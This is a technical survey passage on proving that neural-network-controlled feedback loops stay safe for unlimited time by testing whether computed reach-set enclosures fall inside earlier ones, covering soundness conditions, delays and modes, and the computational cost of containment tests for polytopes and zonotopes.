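# Proving unbounded-time safety of neural control loops by testing reach-set containment

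## Neural control loops, reach sets and the problem of unlimited time

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. At regular intervals, the network receives the system's state and computes a control input, and the system moves to a new state. Such loops steer drones, cars and legged robots. Engineers use reachability analysis to prove that a loop stays out of dangerous states. They compute a set that contains every state the loop could occupy after each step, then check that none of these sets overlaps the dangerous region.

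The usual tools compute reach sets for a fixed number of steps, but most controllers run with no fixed end. Under the right conditions, the computation can stop once a new set lies inside the earlier ones, and the result still covers all later time. A few basic notions are needed to explain those conditions, how much computation it takes to check them, and why they often fail to hold.

### The loop as a map

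The state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers that specify the system's condition. For a car following another car, these might be the position, speed and acceleration of each. The plant is the system being controlled, which engineers model as a function $f$ from the present state and control input to the state one control step later. A step is short; Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) used 0.1 seconds for a neural cruise controller in *NNV*, a paper on an early verification toolbox of that name. Wind, friction and similar influences enter the model as a disturbance $w$. The analysis assumes only that $w$ lies in a known set $W$.

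The controller $\pi$ is typically a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit"). Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces negative entries by zero:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; W_i z_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The last layer only multiplies and adds. Such a network is piecewise affine: the state space falls into regions, and on each region the control is an affine function of the state, that is, a linear function plus a constant. Plant, network and disturbance together give the closed-loop map

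$$F(x) = \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : w \in W \,\},$$

and for a set $S$ of states, $F(S)$ is the union of $F(x)$ over all $x$ in $S$. The map covers the control instants only. A real plant passes through other states between them, and a proof about $F$ leaves those out unless the model accounts for them separately.

A toy loop has all the parts. A cart has position $p$ and velocity $v$, one hidden neuron controls it, and a plus sign marks the value one step later:

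$$p^+ = p + v, \qquad v^+ = v + u + w, \qquad u = -\max(0,\, p + v), \qquad w \in [-0.1,\, 0.1].$$

The cart brakes whenever its next position would be positive and coasts otherwise. It starts with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1 and $v$ anywhere between −1 and 1.

### Reach sets and the fixed horizon

$X_0$ is the set of initial states. The reach set $R_k$ contains all states the loop can be in after exactly $k$ steps, so $R_0 = X_0$ and $R_{k+1} = F(R_k)$. The loop is safe for all time if no $R_k$ intersects the unsafe set $U$.

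Computing reach sets exactly is rarely feasible. Exact methods exist for a linear plant with a ReLU network, but even there a single neuron can split a polyhedron in two, and the pieces multiply from layer to layer. Tools therefore compute an enclosure $E_k$, a set that contains $R_k$ and possibly other states. If $E_k$ does not intersect $U$, neither does $R_k$. If $E_k$ intersects $U$, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "unsafe", because the overlap may consist entirely of states the loop never visits.

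Current work builds the time limit into the problem. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a neural feedback system as safe if, within a given number of steps $T$, every trajectory enters a goal set and none meets the unsafe states. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) posed a similar finite-time problem. Horizons have not grown much since earlier work. Tran and colleagues checked their cruise controller for 5 seconds, or 50 steps, and *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) follows a quadrotor for 10 steps, or one second of flight. The 12 test problems in *Closing the Loop* run for 10 to 50 steps. They come from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues,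 2026) describes the 2026 round. Even these horizons are difficult to verify. The requirements hold in eight of the 12 problems, and the method in *Closing the Loop* certified six of those eight. No tool in the comparison certified the 12-dimensional quadrotor over 50 steps.

A successful check up to step $T$ does not prove that step $T+1$ is safe. Suppose the cart's unsafe set is $p \le -50$. The cart cannot get past −25 in ten steps, so even an exact ten-step check succeeds. But if the cart starts at $p = 0$ with $v = -1$ and meets no disturbance, its next position is never positive, so the network outputs zero at every step. The cart moves one unit left per step and reaches the unsafe set at step 50. A check with a longer horizon would catch this failure but miss a slower one.

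Proving safety for unlimited time also matters for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because training runs in episodes of limited length. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, point out that such a proof also settles whether the controller's behaviour generalises beyond the episodes it trained on. They regard finite-time checks as "of limited use" for systems that run indefinitely. However, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, explain that for many classes of system no algorithm can always decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. For some of these classes, the question becomes decidable only with a finite horizon.

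### How one enclosure step works

Most tools build their enclosures one from the next. A stepwise enclosure starts with a set $E_0$ that contains $X_0$ and then satisfies

$$E_{k+1} \supseteq F(E_k)$$

at every step. The new set must contain the successors of everything in the old set, including the surplus states that the loop never visits. It follows by induction that $E_k$ contains $R_k$: if $R_k \subseteq E_k$, then $R_{k+1} = F(R_k) \subseteq F(E_k) \subseteq E_{k+1}$.

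The computation begins with the network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used neural network verifier, describe the standard method, which traps each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ ranges over $[a, b]$. If $b \le 0$, the neuron outputs zero; if $a \ge 0$, it outputs $z$ unchanged. In the remaining case, $a < 0 < b$, the bounds are

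$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{b}{b-a}\,(z - a)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The affine parts of the network need no approximation. Chaining the bounds through the layers puts each control input between two affine functions of the state, valid over the whole current set. For the cart, $z = p + v$ lies in $[-1, 2]$, so the neuron's output lies between $\alpha(p+v)$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}(p+v+1)$.

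Next, state and control go through the plant, and here it matters that they go together. A cruder method would reduce the control to its range, $u \in [-2, 0]$, and add that to the range of velocities and the disturbance. The next velocity would then lie in $[-3.1, 1.1]$. Everett and colleagues object to this shortcut because it lets both extremes of control act at every state, which hardly ever happens in a real loop: the cart brakes hardest exactly when it moves right fastest. Keeping the affine bounds preserves that link. With $\alpha = 1$,

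$$v^+ \le v - (p + v) + w = -p + w \le 0.1,$$

and from the other line

$$v^+ \ge v - \tfrac{2}{3}(p + v + 1) + w \ge -1.77.$$

The true range is $[-1.1, 0.1]$, so the upper bound is exact and the lower one is loose. The interval's width has shrunk from 4.2 to less than 1.9.

Last comes the shape. If the tool works with boxes, it combines the velocity bounds with the position bounds, $p^+ \in [-1, 2]$, and stores

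$$E_1 = [-1, 2] \times [-1.77,\, 0.1].$$

This box has corners that the cart cannot reach. The cart can arrive at $p^+ = 2$ only from $p = 1$, $v = 1$, and it then brakes to a velocity of at most −0.9, so it never reaches the corner $(2,\, 0.1)$. The next step nevertheless starts from the whole box. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this box-by-box repetition "concrete" reachability analysis and notes that it can give a coarse result.

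Alternatively, the analysis can chain several copies of the loop together and bound step $k$ directly as a function of the initial state. This "symbolic" analysis keeps the dependence between steps and is usually tighter. But its enclosure of $R_{k+1}$ need not contain the successors of everything in its enclosure of $R_k$, so the sequence need not be stepwise. This matters when stopping by containment, but not for a finite check.

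### The shapes that tools compute with

A computer needs a finite description of each set, and the choice of description largely determines how much computation a containment test takes. The simplest shape is a box, which gives an interval for each coordinate. A box in $n$ dimensions takes only $2n$ numbers to describe, but it fits badly around anything slanted. For example, the diamond with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ has area 2, but the smallest box around it is the square $[-1,1]^2$, with area 4.

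A polytope, a bounded set with flat sides, fits better. An H-polytope is a list of linear inequalities,

$$\{\, x : Hx \le h \,\},$$

and a V-polytope is a list of vertices, standing for all their weighted averages:

$$\operatorname{conv}\{v_1, \dots, v_r\} = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i v_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

The diamond has four inequalities, $\pm x_1 \pm x_2 \le 1$, and four vertices, so in the plane the two forms are equally compact. In higher dimensions, their sizes can differ greatly. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) note in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* that a box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides but $2^n$ vertices. In the quadrotor's 12 dimensions, a box has 24 sides and 4,096 vertices. The $n$-dimensional diamond instead has $2n$ vertices and $2^n$ sides. Converting one form into the other takes exponential time in the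 worst case, and Sadraddini and Tedrake consider it often impractical beyond two or three dimensions.

A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$, its generators:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

The diamond is the zonotope with centre 0 and generators $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Zonotopes suit reachability because the two operations needed at every step are easy. An affine map acts on the centre and each generator separately. Adding a disturbance means forming all sums of a state and a disturbance, and if the disturbance set is a zonotope, this only appends its generators to the list. For example, a vertical disturbance of up to 0.1 gives the diamond a third generator, $(0,\, 0.1)$, and turns it into a hexagon. The drawback is that every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so shapes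 such as triangles are excluded.

AH-polytopes lift that restriction. An AH-polytope is the image of an H-polytope under an affine map,

$$\{\, c + Gz \;:\; Hz \le h \,\},$$

where $z$ may have more coordinates than the state. Start from the triangle $y_1 \ge 0$, $y_2 \ge 0$, $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ and add the same vertical disturbance. The result is the set of points $(y_1,\; y_2 + 0.1a)$ with $y$ in the triangle and $-1 \le a \le 1$: a three-dimensional H-polytope, pressed flat onto the plane. It has four corners, $(0,-0.1)$, $(1,-0.1)$, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 1.1)$, and it is not a zonotope. Zonotopes are the AH-polytopes in which $z$ ranges over a box, and star sets with linear constraints belong to the family too. What an AH-polytope lacks is a list of its own sides. The inequalities constrain $z$, and working out the inequalities that hold for the state can again produce exponentially many.

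Template polyhedra fix the directions of the sides in advance. Given a finite list $D$ of directions, the template polyhedron of a set $S$ is

$$\{\, x : d \cdot x \le \rho_S(d) \text{ for all } d \in D \,\}, \qquad \rho_S(d) = \max_{x \in S} d \cdot x .$$

The support function $\rho_S$ measures how far the set $S$ extends in direction $d$. For a zonotope it equals $d \cdot c + \sum_i |d \cdot g_i|$. For an H-polytope it takes one linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints that solvers handle efficiently. The diamond's template polyhedron is the square $[-1,1]^2$ when the template contains only the axis directions, and adding the diagonals gives the diamond itself. Templates suit neural loops well because each side can be computed separately, by maximising $d \cdot x^+$ over the current set or by bounding that maximum from above when the network makes it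 too hard to find. Everett and colleagues compute polytope enclosures in this way, as does the 2026 Taylor-bound method for the quadrotor.

A template may also leave directions out, and the polyhedron is then unbounded. Bacci and colleagues use such a template for two cars whose gap starts between 20 and 40 metres. Two opposite directions are enough to express $20 \le x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \le 40$, where $x_{\text{ego}}$ is the position of the car the network controls. In the plane of the two positions, this is an infinite diagonal strip. It constrains the gap between the cars, which safety depends on, but not their absolute positions on the road.

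### Stopping by containment

Suppose a stepwise computation has produced $E_0, \dots, E_{k-1}$, none of which touches $U$, and the next set $E_k$ lies entirely inside their union. Then $E_k$ adds no new states, and every later state of the loop must lie in the sets already computed, so the computation can stop and the loop is safe for all time. Althoff and colleagues mention containment checks as a general way for set-based tools to recognise states they have already explored. Bacci and colleagues made this condition the stopping rule of the first method for proving time-unbounded safety of neural controllers. Sometimes a single earlier set is enough. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a network to steer a simple wheeled vehicle and found that the enclosure for step 23 lay inside the one for step 22, so the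 vehicle can never leave that set once it is in it. But the enclosures may also keep taking in new states forever, in which case the procedure never stops and proves safety only for the steps it has covered.

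## Which sets to compare, and when stopping is sound

Stopping by containment needs a proof that no later step adds new states, and the proof works only if the tool built its sets in the right way. Let $E_0, \dots, E_k$ be stepwise enclosures with $X_0 \subseteq E_0$, and suppose that none of them meets the unsafe set $U$. Then the loop is safe for all time if any one of these conditions holds:

- $E_k \subseteq E_0 \cup \dots \cup E_{k-1}$ (the union rule);
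- $E_k \subseteq E_j$ for a single earlier step $j$ (the single-set rule);
- $E_k \subseteq X_0$, so that after $k$ steps every state is back in the initial set (the return rule).

The union rule applies whenever the single-set rule or the return rule does. The narrower rules are still useful because checking containment in one set is easier than checking containment in a union, and the return rule also works for some enclosures that are not stepwise.

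### Why containment in the union is enough

Write $I = E_0 \cup \dots \cup E_{k-1}$ and take any state $x$ in $I$. It lies in some $E_j$ with $j \le k-1$. Because the enclosures are stepwise,

$$F(x) \subseteq F(E_j) \subseteq E_{j+1}.$$

If $j < k-1$, then $E_{j+1}$ is one of the sets that make up $I$. If $j = k-1$, then $E_{j+1}$ is $E_k$, which lies in $I$ because the containment test succeeded. Either way $F(x) \subseteq I$, and since $x$ was arbitrary, $F(I) \subseteq I$.

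So $I$ is an invariant set, meaning that once the state is inside, no disturbance in $W$ can push it out. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (2020) defines a "robust invariant set" by the same condition. The initial states lie in $I$, and if $R_m \subseteq I$, then $R_{m+1} = F(R_m) \subseteq F(I) \subseteq I$, so by induction every $R_m$ lies in $I$. Since none of the sets in the union meets $U$, the loop never reaches $U$.

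The proof needs stepwise enclosures, which Bacci and colleagues obtain by propagating the whole previous set at every step. It does not need the tool to be monotone, that is, to always give a smaller set a smaller enclosure. Real tools can fail to do this. Suppose a tool bounds a neuron from below by the line $\alpha z$ and sets $\alpha = 1$ if $b > -a$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, where $[a, b]$ is the neuron's input range. For inputs in $[-3, 2]$ it sets $\alpha = 0$, and the lines confine the output to $[0, 2]$. For the smaller range $[-1, 2]$ it sets $\alpha = 1$, and the output bounds widen to $[-1, 2]$. If such a tool kept running after a successful test, its next set might well extend outside $I$. The proof would still hold, because it applies the true map $F$ to $I$, not the tool, so the loop cannot reach any states outside $I$.

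A one-dimensional loop shows the rule at work. Its network has two hidden neurons:

$$x^+ = x + u + w, \qquad u = -0.5\max(x, 0) + 0.5\max(-x, 0), \qquad |w| \le 0.1.$$

Only one neuron is active at a time, and in both cases $u = -0.5x$, so $x^+ = 0.5x + w$. From $X_0 = [-1, 1]$ the next reach set is $[-0.6, 0.6]$. It lies inside $X_0$, so the computation can stop after one step: the state stays between −1 and 1 forever. (Started from $[1, 2]$, the same loop never passes the test, because each new interval reaches a little further down than all the earlier ones.)

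A tool is not told in advance that the two neurons combine into a straight line, so whether the test succeeds depends on how tightly it bounds them. With the linear bounds described earlier and slope $\alpha = 1$ for both neurons, it gets exactly $[-0.6, 0.6]$, which leads to a proof. With $\alpha = 0$ it gets $[-1.1, 1.1]$, which is not contained in $X_0$, and every further step adds another 0.1 at each end, so the test never succeeds. If the tool reduces the control to its range, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the first enclosure is $[-1.6, 1.6]$, which does not lead to a proof either, although all three enclosures are valid.

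### Comparing with a single earlier set

If $E_k \subseteq E_j$, the proof above holds for the later sets alone, so $E_j \cup \dots \cup E_{k-1}$ is invariant and the sets before step $j$ describe a start-up phase that the loop leaves for good. The single-set rule also shows which set contains the state at each step. The state is back in $E_j$ at step $k$, in $E_{j+1}$ at step $k+1$, and so on, around a cycle of $k-j$ sets. In the wheeled-vehicle example of Chaudhury and colleagues, the cycle has length one, so a single set is invariant.

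The single-set rule can miss a sequence that the union rule catches. Consider

$$x^+ = 1 - 0.5x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.3, \qquad X_0 = [0, 1].$$

The exact reach sets are $R_1 = [0.2, 1.3]$ and $R_2 = [0.05, 1.2]$. The interval $R_2$ extends past $X_0$ on the right and past $R_1$ on the left, but it lies inside their union, $[0, 1.3]$, so the union rule stops the computation at step 2. The single-set rule never stops it, even with exact sets. The ends of the intervals approach $\tfrac{1}{15}$ and $\tfrac{19}{15}$, getting closer at each step. Both ends lie below these limits on even steps and above them on odd steps, so every interval extends past each earlier one at one end.

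Comparing only with the set from the previous step would be cheaper still, but it would miss loops that take several steps to come back. Take a loop in the plane with the closed-loop map

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (1.5\,x_2,\; 0.5\,x_1)$$

and start it from the box $[-1, 1]^2$. One step gives $[-1.5, 1.5] \times [-0.5, 0.5]$, which is too wide to fit in the initial box. The second step swaps the coordinates back. Each has now picked up one factor of 1.5 and one of 0.5, and the result is the initial box scaled by 0.75. The return rule applies with $k = 2$.

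The initial box is not invariant here, because the state $(0, 1)$ moves to $(1.5, 0)$. The loop cannot leave the union of the initial box and the wide, flat box of step 1, which is a nonconvex, cross-shaped region. Every set up to step $k$ must therefore avoid the unsafe set, not just the two sets in the containment test. For example, if the unsafe states are those with $x_1 \ge 1.2$, the initial box and the box of step 2 both avoid them, but the loop can be unsafe at step 1.

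### The trap of enclosures computed directly from the initial set

The symbolic analysis described earlier, which chains $k$ copies of the loop to bound step $k$ directly from $X_0$, need not produce stepwise enclosures. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, call this "one-shot" rather than "recursive" analysis. They proved that for a broad class of network verifiers, the one-shot enclosure is never looser than the recursive one, although it requires analyzing a network $k$ times as large. But for a network trained to imitate an oscillator, one common bounding method gave looser sets in one shot than recursively.

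Containment between direct enclosures proves nothing about later times. For example, the loop $x^+ = x + 1$ with the single initial state 0 has state 1 at step 1 and state 2 at step 2. The intervals $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $[1.5, 2.5]$ are valid enclosures for these two steps, and the second lies inside the first. A tool that stopped here because of this containment would report that the state stays below 2.5 forever, but the state reaches 3 at the next step and grows without limit.

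The proof fails where it uses $F(E_1) \subseteq E_2$. Here $F([0.5, 2.5]) = [1.5, 3.5]$, but $E_2$ leaves out everything above 2.5. A direct enclosure may leave those states out, because no trajectory from 0 is at 2.5 after one step. But then the enclosures don't account for where the surplus states of $E_1$ lead, and the state at step 2 is one of them. Exact reach sets avoid this problem because $F(R_k) = R_{k+1}$ by definition, but tight enclosures can still fail. If the loop drifts by 0.001 per step instead of 1, the same example fails with enclosures that are off by at most 0.0015, and a proof of unbounded-time safety should catch such a slow drift.

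Comparison with the initial set remains sound, provided the tool knows $X_0$ exactly and computed its enclosures from all of it. Suppose a direct enclosure satisfies $E_k \subseteq X_0$. Then $R_k \subseteq E_k \subseteq X_0$. Write $F^i$ for $i$ applications of $F$. For every $i \ge 0$,

$$R_{k+i} = F^i(R_k) \subseteq F^i(X_0) = R_i.$$

So each reach set from step $k$ onwards lies inside the one $k$ steps earlier, and every state the loop can reach lies in one of $R_0, \dots, R_{k-1}$. The enclosures $E_0, \dots, E_{k-1}$ contain these sets, and the tool has already checked them against $U$. The argument uses only $R_k \subseteq E_k$, which holds for any valid enclosure. What happens to surplus states doesn't matter, because $X_0$ has none.

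Some tools mix the two methods. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) describes an algorithm that does as many direct computations as it can within a given time limit. It first bounds steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time from $X_0$. When the next computation would be too slow, it jumps ahead from the last set it found, several steps at a time. On test problems including a pendulum and a car, the algorithm matched the accuracy of an earlier hand-tuned mixture in 20–70% less time.

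In a mixed sequence, a set $E_a$ can serve as the outer set of a containment test if the later sets account for all of it, surplus included:

$$F^i(E_a) \subseteq E_{a+i} \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k-a.$$

In a stepwise sequence, every set meets this condition. In Sidrane and Tumova's sequence, $X_0$ and every set from which a jump starts meet it, but the sets in between in general do not. If $E_k$ lies in a union of sets that meet the condition, the trajectory from any state in $E_k$ passes through the computed sets in order, from one of the sets in the union back to $E_k$, and the argument repeats. A larger time budget makes the enclosures tighter but leaves fewer of them to compare with. Sidrane and Tumova show that with an unlimited budget the algorithm computes every set from $X_0$, so only the return rule can apply.

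A tool may also compute both kinds of enclosure and keep their intersection, which is sensible for a finite horizon. This destroys the stepwise property too, since the intersection can remove successors of surplus states that the previous set still contains. Containment between such sets is still a useful hint. If $E_k$ lies inside an $E_j$ that does not meet the condition, the tool can restart from $E_j$. If the new computation produces a later set inside $E_j$, and all its sets and those that led to $E_j$ avoid $U$, the loop is safe for all time.

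### What has to be part of the state

All the proofs assume that the current state and a fresh disturbance determine the next state. If the next state depends on anything else, the same $x$ can have different futures, and containment between sets of $x$ does not prove unbounded-time safety.

Delays are an easy way to get this wrong. Suppose a controller computes the command $-2x$ but the plant applies it one period late:

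$$x^+ = x + u, \qquad u^+ = -2x.$$

The loop starts with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a stored command $u = 0$. After one step $x$ has not moved, so its range is still $[-1, 1]$ and a containment test on $x$ alone succeeds. But from $x = 1$, the next positions are 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, and the oscillation keeps growing. A test on pairs $(x, u)$ correctly fails, because every initial pair has $u = 0$, while the pairs one step later are $(x, -2x)$, which are not contained in the initial set.

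Real controllers have such delays because a network takes time to run. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analyse a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, over a horizon of 20 seconds. The system issues one of five turn commands every second. Each command is computed from the aircraft's positions and takes effect one second later. The previous command also determines which of five networks runs. They therefore define the state as the physical state together with the current command, and they store a separate collection of boxes for each command. A containment test on such sets would have to compare each box only with earlier boxes for the same command.

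Without the delay, the comparison can leave out the stored command if it is made at control instants. In the usual arrangement, called zero-order hold, the network reads the state at a control instant and the plant then receives the same command until the next one. The old command is replaced at each control instant, so the physical state alone determines what follows. Between control instants, what follows also depends on the command being held. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) handles this by adding the command to the state as an extra variable that stays constant during each period. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's output at a control instant and following the plant's differential equation up to the next. Both methods produce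 a set for every control instant, and these are the sets to compare.

Safety between control instants must be checked separately. Let $B_j$ contain all states that the plant passes through between instants $j$ and $j+1$, starting from anywhere in $E_j$. If the union rule holds for the sets $E_j$ and none of $B_0, \dots, B_{k-1}$ meets $U$, the loop is safe at every moment, because at each control instant the state lies in some $E_j$ with $j < k$, and it stays in $B_j$ until the next instant. The sets $B_j$ do not have to pass a containment test. They also cannot serve as outer sets, because a state in $B_j$ at a control instant is about to receive a new command, whereas the tool computed $B_j$ under the old one.

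Checking for collisions only at discrete instants can miss them. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet of each other. Flying head-on, they close 1,300 feet in one control period, so they could be 650 feet apart at one instant and again at the next, having flown through each other in between. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for looking only at discrete instants. Their method computes a reach set for each instant and another for each interval between instants.

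Some controllers follow a reference trajectory, a planned path that changes over time, so the map $F$ is different at every step. Adding a clock variable to the state makes the map fixed again, but a clock that only counts up never returns to an earlier value, so no set can lie inside an earlier one. If the reference repeats every $N$ steps, the clock only needs to store the step number modulo $N$. A set can then lie inside an earlier one, but only if both are from the same point in the cycle.

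Switched systems need their mode in the state for the same reason. Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala (2021), in *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller*, studied a small race car that steers towards points midway between the walls of a track. Its controller is a geometric formula rather than a network. They modelled the track as a series of straight pieces, each with its own mode and coordinate system, so the same coordinates refer to different places in different modes. Using CORA, a reachability toolbox, they found that on one track the reach set in mode 3 of the second lap lay inside the one from mode 3 of the first. This proved that the car completes the lap and never hits a wall on any later one. The computation took about a minute per track on five tracks. On tracks with turns sharper than 90 degrees, the enclosures were too loose to prove safety.

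Karimi and colleagues also used a closed sequence to shorten other computations. CORA failed on a larger set of starting positions, so they cut the set into pieces. Once one piece had led to a closed sequence, they followed each remaining piece only until it entered the sets already computed. Stopping there is sound even though the sets came from different initial states, because any trajectory that enters the union of a closed sequence stays in it.

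### Fixed-point checks in earlier tools

Tools for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with jumps between modes, used containment as a stopping rule well before anyone applied it to neural controllers. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial, presents the standard reachability loop for a bounded horizon and says that, for an unbounded one, the loop should stop when the new states lie among those already computed. Since the tool stores the old states as a list of polytopes, the tutorial proposes to "sift" the new set through the list and check whether anything remains. It adds that the loop may never stop. Termination is not guaranteed even when the variables are bounded. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) gives an example in which every variable stays between 0 and 1, but the exact computation in HyTech, an early verifier,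 never ends because the reachable set is not a finite union of polyhedra.

Later tools also use containment to avoid redundant work during the analysis. *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* (Frehse, 2015) describes an algorithm, added to the SpaceEx platform, that keeps one list of explored sets and another of sets still waiting. Before following a jump, the algorithm drops any part of the new set that lies inside a set on either list, and it finishes when the waiting list is empty. Dropping a part that lies inside a waiting set is sound because the algorithm must explore that waiting set before it can finish.

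In both this algorithm and JuliaReach, an open-source toolbox, it matters whether the containment test comes before or after sets are merged. After a jump, tools often merge several sets into one convex set to limit the number of sets. Merging $[0, 1]$ and $[2, 3]$ gives $[0, 3]$, which can fail a test that both pieces would pass. Frehse tests before merging, so the states that merging adds cannot make the test fail. According to *JuliaReach* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019), the toolbox checks for inclusion after every jump, and the user chooses whether it does so before or after merging. Testing after merging takes fewer comparisons, but the inner sets are larger.

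A grid avoids geometric containment tests. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analysed a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They described the aircraft by its distance from the centre line and its heading, divided the possible values into rectangular cells, and computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell within one time step. This gives a graph with an arrow from every cell to each of its possible successors. A search follows the arrows from the initial cells until the set of reached cells stops changing. The arrows are computed from whole cells, so the sets are stepwise by construction. If the search keeps every cell it has found, it must also stop, because the number of cells is finite.

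The controller that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study acts continuously rather than at fixed instants, so they must account for the motion within each time step. For each cell, they replace the network with a linear formula plus an error bound, valid only in a region around the cell. They test whether all states within the time step stay inside that region, and if some do not, they enlarge the region and repeat the computation. Using cells, they can check whether one set lies inside another by comparing two lists. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a grid that takes little computation for two variables is infeasible for the 12 of a quadrotor.

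## What an exact containment test costs for polytopes and zonotopes

Tools that work without a grid have to compare the sets geometrically. This can take microseconds or be infeasible with any known algorithm, depending on how the sets are represented.

An exact test returns "yes" whenever containment holds and "no" whenever it fails. It can run in polynomial time if the tool has either the inequalities of the outer set or the vertices of the inner set. With the outer inequalities, the tool can check one at a time whether the whole inner set satisfies them. With the inner vertices, it only has to check those points, because a convex outer set that contains them contains the whole inner set. For every other pair of the usual forms, the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

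| Inner set | Outer H-polytope | Outer V-polytope | Outer zonotope or AH-polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-polytope | arithmetic only | one linear program per inner vertex | one linear program per inner vertex |
| Zonotope | closed formula | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| H-polytope | one linear program per outer inequality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| AH-polytope | one linear program per outer inequality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

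### When the outer set comes as inequalities

Let the inner set be the H-polytope $H_x x \le h_x$ and the outer set the H-polytope $H_y x \le h_y$. For each outer inequality, a linear program finds the largest value that its left side takes on the inner set. Containment holds exactly when none of these maxima exceeds the corresponding entry of $h_y$. By linear-programming duality, this is the same as asking for a matrix $\Lambda$ with

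$$\Lambda H_x = H_y, \qquad \Lambda h_x \le h_y, \qquad \Lambda \ge 0.$$

Each row of $\Lambda$ contains the multipliers used to derive one outer inequality from a sum of inner ones. Suppose the inner set is the triangle $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Adding $-x_2 \le 0$ to $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ gives the outer inequality $x_1 \le 1$, so it holds on the whole triangle.

Sadraddini and Tedrake point out that solving the separate linear programs is often faster than solving the single large one. For two boxes written as general H-polytopes in 12 dimensions, there are 24 separate programs with 12 variables each, while the single program has the 576 entries of $\Lambda$ as variables. The single program is useful when the inner set is not fixed yet, for example when containment is a constraint in an optimisation that chooses the controller.

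An inner AH-polytope $\{c + Gz : Hz \le h\}$ adds little difficulty. The linear program maximises $d \cdot (c + Gz)$ over $z$ instead of $d \cdot x$ over $x$, so the tool does not need to compute inequalities in $x$ for the inner set.

For an inner zonotope, the support function gives the maximum directly. A zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_m$ lies inside an H-polytope exactly when

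$$d \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^m |d \cdot g_i| \;\le\; h$$

for every outer inequality $d \cdot x \le h$. Suppose the outer set is the hexagon

$$|x_1| \le 1, \qquad |x_2| \le 1, \qquad |x_1 - x_2| \le 1.1,$$

and the inner zonotope has centre $(0.1, 0)$ and generators $(0.5, 0.2)$, $(0.3, -0.4)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. The largest value of $x_1$ is $0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9$, the smallest is −0.7, and $x_2$ stays between −0.7 and 0.7. The zonotope therefore fits in the square $[-1,1]^2$. But the largest value of $x_1 - x_2$ is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.2$, so it does not fit in the hexagon. The signs inside the absolute values also reveal where it sticks out: adding the first two generators to the centre and subtracting the third gives the point $(0.9, -0.3)$, where $x_1 - x_2 = 1.2$.

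If the outer set is a box, $d \cdot g_i$ is an entry of the generator $g_i$, up to sign. Testing a zonotope with 600 generators against a box in 12 dimensions takes 7,200 absolute values and some additions.

The containment test is easier still for tools that use the same template at every step, because each set is a list of bounds in the same directions. If no bound of the new set exceeds the corresponding bound of the old one, the new set lies inside the old one. The converse also holds when the new set's bounds are tight, meaning that the set touches each of them.

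### When the outer set comes as vertices

A point $v$ lies in the V-polytope with vertices $w_1, \dots, w_r$ exactly when there are weights $\lambda_j \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy $\sum_j \lambda_j w_j = v$. Checking whether such weights exist is a linear program. Testing whether the polytope contains another V-polytope takes one such program per vertex of the inner one.

Containment is much harder to test when the inner set is an H-polytope and the outer set is a V-polytope. Freund and Orlin (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* that this problem is coNP-complete. It is hard because the inner set may have exponentially many vertices, and any one of them could be the only one outside the outer set.

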